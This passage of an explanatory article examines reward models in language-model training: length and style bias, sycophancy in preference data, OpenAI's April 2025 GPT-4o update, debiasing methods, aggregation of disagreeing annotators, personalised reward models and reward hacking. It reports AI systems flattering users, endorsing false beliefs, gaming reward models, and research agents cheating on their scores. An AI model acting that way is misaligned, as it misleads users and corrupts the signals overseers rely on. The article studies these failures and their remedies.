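Even when the longer answer looks wrong, the model scores it 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35 points higher than the other and gives it a 79% chance of being chosen. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the longer answer in every pair, and it is right 90% of the time on pairs like those in training.

Suppose a policy trained against this reward model learns to write long answers whether or not they are correct, and the longer answer is correct in only 30% of the new pairs. The reward model's weights have not changed, so its accuracy falls to 30%, which is worse than guessing. A model that ignored length would have been right 70% of the time on both sets of pairs.

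Developers could have produced that model by balancing the training data so that the correct answer was the longer one in half of the pairs. The weight on length would then have been log 1, or zero. But accuracy on a test that resembled the original data would have dropped from 90% to 70%, making the better model look worse. When Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT by length, accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, while the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. On RLCD, a correlation of 0.62 remained after balancing.

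No annotator made a mistake in this example. If annotators also liked length for its own sake, it would be a real cause of their choices, and so would keep some weight even in data where long answers were correct no more often than short ones.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect with truthfulness and instruction-following, which have a 0.63 correlation in the UltraFeedback dataset. They generated artificial preferences that weighted truthfulness at 25% and instruction-following at 75%, then built training sets in which the two were correlated to different degrees. A model trained with a correlation of 0.6 was 67.8% accurate on new pairs of the same kind and 59.7% accurate on pairs where the correlation was negative. A model trained with no correlation also dropped, from 69.3% to 64.5%, so the training correlation explains only part of the fall. It lowered accuracy on the negatively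 correlated pairs by about 5 points.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also warn about confounding, which arises when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers. A doctor is more likely to ask a specialised question, to get an answer full of medical terms, and to like it. A reward model cannot learn from such data whether the terms suited the question or the reader. In a simulation, some annotators cared only about helpfulness and others only about harmlessness. When each group saw only the prompts that went with its own goal, three reward models were all less than 55% accurate at predicting the group's choices on the other prompts. Mixing the prompts improved all three, and the models designed to separate features of the text from the annotator's goal improved most. Assigning prompts to annotators at random is the most reliable fix, but it rules out the cheapest source of data,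 which is users judging answers to their own questions.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Changing one feature of an answer while keeping the rest shows more directly what a reward model responds to. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote that version to remove it, so both answers in the final pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

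The preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time. Agreement was highest on lists, which the preference models chose 89.5% of the time and people usually chose too. This shared preference may be a bias, depending on whether the people who picked a list would have found it more useful than a paragraph, which a quick comparison cannot show.

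The researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the public dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. In the test pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. So the people in this experiment mildly disliked features that the reward model favored, and a slight imbalance in the training data may have been enough to cause the model to favor them.

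### Agreeable answers

In this literature, sycophancy means seeking the user's approval in unwanted ways, such as by confirming a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested, then looked for a cause in the preference data.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression on these features predicted the annotators' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors that an answer would be chosen. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators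 also tended to favour truthful answers.

In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. In 95% of cases, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored an answer that endorsed the misconception above one that briefly corrected it. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. People also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

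The 95% figure is easy to overinterpret because the reward model may have been responding to the detail in the sycophantic answers as much as to their agreement. The brief corrections were written by people and gave no reasons, while each sycophantic answer was a detailed argument selected by another reward model as the best of 4,096 attempts. The 45% figure is more informative because both answers gave reasons, although only the sycophantic ones had been selected this way. The annotators also had no internet access, so on the hardest items they may have been unable to tell which answer was right.

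Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made some kinds of sycophancy less common, but reinforcement learning against the same reward model made some kinds more common. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model cannot have been its only source.

The most thorough re-test weakens the claim that annotators reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They used an AI grader to rate how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members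 of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries.

Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. When users made valid factual claims, the difference was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. One plausible reason for the variation is that Chatbot Arena's voters were judging answers to their own claims, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

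Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train reward models on these data, but they suggest that even when annotators rightly prefer agreement with valid claims, their choices could lead a reward model to favour agreement in general. Sycophancy could then arise in the same way as the preference for length in the worked example, even if no annotator wanted to be flattered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

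OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

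In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes to memory and newer data. According to this account, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

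A thumbs-up is more likely than an annotator's comparison to reward flattery, because the user sees only one answer, with no franker alternative beside it, and the answer is often about the user's own plan or opinion. By contrast, the annotators in Sharma and colleagues' experiment did not hold the misconceptions they were reading about. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a collection of reactions, reports a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

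OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good. Its standard evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but the trial could hardly have exposed the problem because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI had used to train the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

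The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavioural problems, such as those with deception or personality, block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and feedback collection that gives more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

It is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed to the episode. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without that signal. It also said that memory of past conversations makes sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found support for this in 14 models from several companies. Putting a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3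 to 21.4 points. A better reward model might make a policy less sensitive to such profiles, but the profiles are added after training.

### Correcting for length and style

The simplest way to shorten answers is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each token they contain. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on two of their three datasets. On the third, the answers became shorter, but AI judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers only 44% of the time.

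A penalty can also replace one bias with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against a recent reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same. This is probably because several features accompany good answers in the data, so when length no longer raises the reward, training reinforces the others more strongly.

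Lamparth and colleagues prove that ordinary tests cannot show whether a developer has removed a bias from a reward model, moved it to another feature, or overcorrected so far that good answers lose to worse ones. All three outcomes can produce identical results on a fixed set of answers, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer, because the set may not contain the answers that the new policy will write. Developers therefore need to optimise policies against the corrected reward and measure several features of the resulting answers, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias.

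One method estimates how much a reward model's score rises with the length of an answer and subtracts that part. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this method raised the average score of 33 reward models on the RewardBench test by 3.11 points, although RewardBench is a fixed set of answers. Corrections can also be too weak or go too far. The debiasing method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* lowered the correlation with length only from 0.53 to 0.47, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) detected overcorrection in reward models trained to have no length bias.

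Style control applies the same idea to the evaluation of finished models. The evaluator adds the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ × (length of A − length of B))

and estimates γ together with the scores. Setting γ to zero afterwards gives the win rate that the models would be expected to have if their answers were equally long. Counts of headings, lists and bold text can go into the formula in the same way. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that controlling for length in AlpacaEval, an automatic test with an AI judge, raised its agreement with Chatbot Arena's human voters from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the AI judge liked length more than the voters did. The method cannot tell padding from substance, however, and an answer that is longer because it includes a necessary warning loses some of the credit for it.

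Counterfactual pairs avoid this by training the reward model on examples of padding labelled as worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. After further training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose such answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. But disagreement was still substantial, and someone has to think of a bias before writing pairs against it.

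Predicting people's choices more accurately does not show that a reward model has captured what they intend. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave reward models the length of each answer as an explicit input, along with measures of refusal, toxicity and relevance to the prompt. On HH-RLHF, the chance that a randomly chosen preferred answer from the test set outscored a randomly chosen rejected one rose from below 74% to as much as 84%. If annotators choose partly by length, a model given the length will predict their choices better and reproduce their bias more closely.

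### Automating the search for remedies

Developers can also train the unwanted behaviour out of the policy without changing the reward model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to do this. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For up to 48 hours, five agents at a time read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each one for about half an hour on one processor and shared the results.

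Several rules made it harder to improve the score without improving the behaviour. Each failure was tested with three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve the results on every one or it scored zero. The evaluators rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the benchmark questions, and they did not know about an additional benchmark that the researchers held back.

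For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the failure in nearly all simulated conversations designed to provoke it. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The improvement was partial. In two comparisons that tested parts of the system, the complete version closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

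The agents also outperformed people, though not on equal terms. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on an idea, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported method. Most often, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

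In a further test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. They had to reduce all ten failures together, and the evaluators rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. This rule guards against the kind of substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe, at least among the ten failures. With about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

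All of this depends on having a measure of the failure. The sycophancy benchmarks tested whether a model abandons the truth when a user states a different belief, which is a narrower failure than the flattery and encouragement of the GPT-4o update. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that where no good measure exists, automated research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their agents have no target if a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They propose training models to predict such failures from the behaviour of earlier systems, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a test.

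## Whose preferences does a single score represent?

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs. Some of their disagreement came from haste and close calls, but some probably arose because they wanted different things. The Bradley–Terry loss treats both kinds of disagreement as noise around one shared set of scores. Training a reward model on many people's choices therefore resolves their conflicts by a rule that the developers may never have considered.

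### The voting rule in the loss

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. It proves that if data are unlimited and every pair of answers comes up equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer. This is because the best fit has to match each answer's total wins, so an answer with more wins needs a higher score. The resulting ranking is the same as that of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

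Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. These are the shares of people who choose each answer over each rival:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B has the higher average. If we fix A's score at zero, the fit gives B a score of 0.31 and C a score of −1.24. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but 60% actually choose A. A policy trained on these scores would learn to give B.

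B is a defensible winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. But B's lead over A depends on whether C is included and on how often annotators see each pair.

If annotators compare A with B twice as often as they compare either with C, B wins (2 × 40% + 100%) / 3 = 60% of its comparisons, the same as A, and the fit gives the two answers equal scores. If they compare A with B even more often, A comes first. A also comes first if they compare B with C less than a third as often as they compare each of the other pairs. Nobody's preferences have changed in either case. Such shifts can easily happen because developers take most answers from their own models. Once a policy has learned to avoid C, nearly all new pairs will compare A with B, and the next reward model may rank A above B.

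Public rankings of language models have the same weakness. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that developers could raise a model's rank by choosing which other models to enter. The paper tests a variant of the Borda count that gives 1, 1/2 and 1/3 of a point to a voter's first, second and third choices. In the example above, A would win under this rule, averaging 0.73 points to B's 0.70. But the rule needs a complete ranking from every voter, which the paper approximates by grouping voters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by rank, only the Borda count can be calculated from pairwise percentages alone. Counting how many rivals each answer beats by a majority would also favour A, but developers would first have to estimate those percentages for every pair.

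The Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If some of the people who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, they would lower B's average without lowering A's. A fifth of all annotators would have to do this to bring B level with A. That is unlikely in a paid, supervised workforce, but more plausible on a public website where anyone can vote.

### How strongly people feel

A choice between two answers records which one a person likes better, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. For a minority, that information may decide whether they can afford to study. If developers train the chatbot on users' choices, it will learn to leave the grant out.

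The same thing can happen when nobody's taste is involved. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks robot policies by their performance and includes one that scores 1 on 70% of attempts and 0 on the rest. This policy wins about 70% of its comparisons with a policy that averages 0.85, so a Bradley–Terry ranking puts it first despite its lower average. Collecting more data reduces the uncertainty in the ranking but doesn't change the order.

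In general, no method can recover average benefit from such choices. Suppose half of the users would gain 3 points from seeing B instead of A, and the other half would lose 1. The average user would gain 1 point. If instead the first half would gain 1 and the other half would lose 3, the average user would lose 1 point. The votes split evenly in both cases, so the data are identical. But under milder disagreement, where people's opinions scatter around the average in the same way for every answer and independently from one answer to the next, the Bradley–Terry ranking does match the ranking by average benefit.

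The impossibility result assumes that people always choose the answer they like better. If their choices are instead noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a person who would pick an answer nine times in ten prefers it more strongly than one who would pick it six times in ten. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that one choice per person still isn't enough to tell which answer people prefer on average. Suppose 80% of students prefer the answer without the grant by 0.5 points, and 20% prefer the answer with it by 3 points. The answer without the grant wins 0.8 × σ(0.5) + 0.2 × σ(−3), or 51% of single votes, but the average preference favours including the grant by 0.2 points. This happens because the S-shaped curve σ flattens at its ends, so strong preferences affect the vote less than in proportion to their strength.

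Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, studied how many choices each person would have to make. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit that the ranking has to detect, and one of their methods needs only a constant number on average. But the same person has to judge the same pair of systems on the same task several times, with independent noise each time, and real people would remember their first choice. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

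### Two tests of fit to the individual

Recent benchmarks test whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. The results look poor, but the two best-known tests measure different things, and neither measures how a single score represents people who disagree about the same answers.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether a reward model responds to a preference expressed in the prompt. They had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 requests, varying the formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then paired each answer with a new prompt that made it the right one of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also had two paraphrases.

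The best of the 24 model configurations picked the right answer out of four 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It used Qwen3-235B, a large open language model, to rank all four answers at once. A much smaller scalar reward model, with 8 billion parameters, was almost as accurate at 49.16% and chose correctly in 69.97% of pairs. Picking the best of four requires three correct comparisons, which would happen only 34% of the time if they were independent, so the drop from 70% to 49% is less severe than it looks. The large model's instability is more worrying, because it ranked the answers in the same order for all three phrasings of a request only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the small model.

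A single scalar reward model could in principle score 100% on RMGAP, because the prompt states the preference. The models' lower scores therefore show that they are bad at using stated preferences, not that one score cannot serve many people. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, so the results also don't show how reward models would perform with real users. The researchers checked only a random 20% of the items by hand, so some prompts may suit more than one answer.

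*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) concerns preferences that a question leaves out. It starts from questions on public forums, where people had also described in detail what they needed. For each of 2,830 questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the asker's personal criteria and one that avoided them. People then rated the answers from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, the first kind averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and the second about 1.5. Both kinds scored well for factual accuracy.

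The highest accuracy was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash itself achieved on questions about lifestyle and personal development. Its accuracy on arts and entertainment was 72.36%. In these tests, the reward models saw the question and the answers but nothing about the person. They could reach 100% only by luck, and the highest achievable accuracy is unknown. With the person's profile and criteria, Gemini's accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the labels are consistent and the missing information accounts for most of the gap. A model could also score well above 50% without personal insight, because the rejected answers were slightly less helpful in general (4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones) and some personal criteria are things nearly everyone wants.

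Adding a person's past questions directly to the prompt usually made general-purpose reward models less accurate. Their accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria. Reward models therefore need some way to work out what a person's history implies for the current question.

It is also unclear how well the benchmark predicts the quality of a trained policy. Ma and colleagues trained policies against six scalar reward models and found a rank correlation of 0.37 between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy's answers. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best policy. The benchmark still predicted policy quality better than two earlier personal benchmarks did, but six models are too few to establish much.

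### Keeping the disagreement

Developers who want to represent disagreement can have the reward model output a distribution instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to give each answer a mean μ and a spread s, with the loss

loss = −log Φ((μ_c − μ_r) / √(s_c² + s_r²))

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution and c and r stand for the chosen and rejected answers. Answers on which people disagree get a wide spread. Another version gives probabilities to ten possible scores. Neither needs extra data from each person, or even a record of who made which choice.

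The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The kind of prompt revealed which goal applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite goal. They then used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. The ten-score version did so in 32.1% of pairs when the researchers compared average scores, but in 13.4% when they judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

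Judging answers by their worst scores is a sensible way to avoid harm, but it may not help the students who need the Pell Grant. A wide spread of scores shows that people disagree, and a cautious developer may penalise an answer because a minority values it highly. The distribution also doesn't show which users are in the minority, so the policy still gives everyone the same answer.

Mixture models assume that people belong to a few types, or are blends of them. A new person has to make a few choices before the model can identify their type or blend. Suppose there are two equally common types and each choice matches the person's type 73% of the time. The model would then classify 73% of people correctly from one choice, and 82% from the majority of three choices. Such estimates are optimistic, because real people may not fit any type well.

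The evidence for these models is mixed. Variational preference learning (VPL) infers a hidden variable for each person from a few of their choices. In one set of tests with user profiles, Ma and colleagues compared VPL with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in three subject areas. VPL was more accurate in all three when both used an 8-billion-parameter language model, but less accurate in all three, by 11 to 14 percentage points, with a 3-billion-parameter model.

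Once a developer has identified groups of users, they can train the policy to optimise for whichever group fares worst. Sahoo and colleagues mention one such method, MaxMin-RLHF, which models users as a mixture of groups. In the three-answer example, if a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0, this rule picks B, because A and C each give one group 0 points. The rule needs enough data to fit scores for every group, including groups with few annotators, and those scores must be comparable across groups. The Bradley–Terry loss fixes only the differences between scores within each group, so which group counts as worst off depends partly on where the developer sets each group's zero. A very small group could also determine the outcome for everyone else.

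### A reward model for each person

P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a generative reward model that writes its own scoring criteria for each person. It uses three of the person's past choices, plus any preferences they have stated, to describe what they seem to want in the current situation. It then turns this description into weighted criteria and scores the answers against them. The criteria can change with the question. For one user, the criteria included creativity for recommending music but not for discussing moral responsibility, where philosophical engagement and openness to different viewpoints counted for 15 points out of 100.

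The researchers tested how much data personalisation takes, using conversations from 131 Chatbot Arena users. With one past choice per person, an 8-billion-parameter P-GenRM was 59.8% accurate. Two choices raised this to 64.6% and three to 72.7%, but a fourth made no difference. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size, trained on data from the same population and given no personal information, reached 67.2%, so personalisation with only one or two choices per person did worse than ignoring individual differences. On the PRISM dataset, tested with 720 users, the full P-GenRM had a smaller advantage, at 65.3% against 63.3%.

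P-GenRM also sorts users into 50 groups and can average its scores for a person with scores based on the preferences of others in the same group. Generating 16 judgements from the person's own history and 8 from similar users raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena to 75.9%. Similar users' preferences were a poor replacement for the person's own choices, though. With only the 8 judgements from similar users, accuracy dropped to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and was 57.7% on PRISM.

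Three choices is a reasonable number to request from a regular user, although Chatbot Arena's voters averaged fewer than three. On PRISM, personalisation didn't seem to favour the larger groups, since average accuracy was the same whether the researchers weighted groups equally or by size. Accuracy still ranged from 58% in the worst-served group to 75% in the best. P-GenRM is also slower than a scalar model because it generates written reasoning before giving a score.

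### Flattery and division

The main worry about personal reward models is that they may learn a person's weaknesses along with their needs. Someone who tends to choose answers that agree with them will get a reward model that favours agreement, with no other annotators to dilute the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short user profile made inappropriate agreement more common, which suggests that the risk is real, even though they added the profiles to finished chatbots. Personal models could also divide people. Two users on opposite sides of a political dispute might each get an account of it that confirms what they already think.

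Developers could personalise some qualities of an answer and keep others common to everyone. They could use a user's past choices to set the length, tone and technical level, and a shared reward model or a factual check to assess whether the answer is true and safe. The benchmarks suggest that this is possible at least for many everyday questions. Zhou and Li varied the style of mathematical answers while checking that they were correct, and in Personalized RewardBench even the rejected answers averaged more than 4.5 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

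P-GenRM does not separate taste from truth. Factual accuracy is one of the criteria it infers from the user's choices, with a weight of 20 out of 100 in the music example and 25 in the moral one. A user who cared little about accuracy could presumably get a reward model that gave it little weight. Developers could fix the weight in advance, but that works better for recipes than for politics, where people disagree about which claims are matters of fact. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which used ratings pooled from many users, showed that a shared reward model does not reliably prevent flattery either. The case for separating taste from truth therefore applies to both kinds of model, but it is more urgent for personal ones.

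### Is the cost exponential?

Sahoo and colleagues call the conflict between representativeness, tractability and robustness the alignment trilemma. Their definitions do not support the claim that the resources needed to achieve all three grow exponentially. If that claim is true, representing everyone is infeasible in practice.

They call a policy ε-representative if the developer's estimate of its value is within ε of the average value that people in the population assign to it. This is a requirement on the estimate, and a policy that everyone disliked would satisfy it as long as the developer knew. It is also an average, which pollsters routinely estimate from samples. If each person rates the policy from 0 to 1, the number of randomly chosen people needed for 95% confidence is at most

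n = log(2 / 0.05) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01, this is about 18,400 people, whether the population is one million or eight billion. Training has to choose between many policies, so the estimates should be accurate for all of them at once, but even for a million candidate policies, n rises only to about 87,500. Comparisons are less informative than ratings, but Aiyer and Shao show that the number of people and tasks needed to rank a set of systems grows polynomially, roughly in proportion to the number of systems and to 1/ε².

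Robustness, as the trilemma defines it, is no harder to check by sampling. A policy is δ-robust if its average value stays above a minimum under at least a fraction 1 − δ of disturbances drawn from some set, such as new kinds of prompt or corrupted data. For δ = 0.001, testing about 3,000 random disturbances without a failure would give 95% confidence that the policy is robust. Surveying 18,400 people about each disturbance would take about 55 million ratings, which would be expensive, but the number of ratings needed does not grow exponentially.

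The exponential term comes from a stronger demand, for evidence from every possible context. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are 2⁵⁰ contexts, or about 10¹⁵. A developer would need evidence from each one only if the policy had to be right in all of them and people's preferences in one context couldn't be predicted from their preferences in others. The paper's ideal policy must perform well under the worst possible disturbance, but the paper's definition of robustness allows a small share of failures. Preferences also have structure. If each feature changed what people want by a fixed amount, there would be 50 amounts to learn. Real preferences are more complicated, but reward models work at all only because people want similar answers in similar contexts.

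Oddly, the formula for the bound also divides by n, which is the population size elsewhere in the paper, so the bound gets weaker as the population grows. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may be too pessimistic in particular settings.

Their figures for current practice are also shaky. They put the usual amount of data at 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, but the OpenAI summary project had already collected 64,832 by 2020. They put the typical number of annotators at about 1,000, but InstructGPT had roughly 40. They estimate that current systems misjudge values by more than 0.3 to 0.5 across cultures, but concede that they offer no empirical validation of where current systems stand. They warn that robustness collapses if about 5% of annotations are corrupt. For an average of ratings between 0 and 1, corrupting 5% of them can move the result by at most 0.05. That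 could reverse a close ranking, but in the three-answer example it would at most bring A level with B.

Their complaint about who does the labelling is more convincing. Forty contractors who passed the same screening are not a random sample of the world, and collecting more comparisons from them would not change that. Averaging over a representative sample would not protect minorities either. If developers wanted estimates within 0.01 for each of 1,000 cultural or social groups, they would need about 18 million people, which falls within the 10 to 100 million samples that Sahoo and colleagues consider necessary for global representation. The number of people needed rises in proportion to the number of groups, so it depends heavily on which differences between people the developer decides to count.

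## What happens when a system is trained hard against a reward model?

Training a policy against a reward model usually improves its answers at first. If training goes on long enough, the reward model's score keeps rising but the answers stop improving and often get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. They also call it reward hacking, especially when the policy has learned a trick that the reward model overrates. In their terms, the score is the proxy reward and the true quality it stands for is the gold reward. The pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target.

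### How a search for high scores finds errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. A developer draws n answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose a reward model correctly scores 999 in every 1,000 answers, and the true quality of those answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining one in 1,000 has an odd feature that no annotator has seen. Its true quality is −2, but the reward model scores it 10.

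| Answers sampled | Chance of an odd answer among them | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.22 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.52 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.00 | −2.00 |

This reward model would pick the better of two random answers about 99.8% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the fault. Yet the answer it scores highest out of 1,000 is on average slightly worse than one picked at random.

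Reinforcement learning reaches the same result by repetition. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above average. If an odd answer turns up once and scores 10, the next batch contains more answers like it. As in Pong, training also moves the policy towards behaviour that no annotator has judged, where the reward model's errors are likely to be larger.

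### When the gain is real but smaller than it looks

Some of the gap between proxy and gold reward is harmless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens when the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. An answer can then score highly because it is good or because the noise happened to favour it, and picking high scores selects for both. If X and Z both follow bell curves, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score s is

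E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy gain that is a real gain in quality. If quality has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, the share is 1/1.5, or two-thirds. An answer that scores 3 points above average therefore has an expected quality 2 points above average. This is regression to the mean, so researchers call it the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

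Regressional error cannot make answers worse, because the fraction is positive whenever answers differ in quality, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward. Gold reward can fall only if there are errors of another kind. The errors in the table above are rare, very large and tied to bad answers, so they are neither bell-shaped nor independent of quality.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the falls in their experiments to extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that held in the training data no longer holds outside it. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour longer answers may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

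### Measuring the curve

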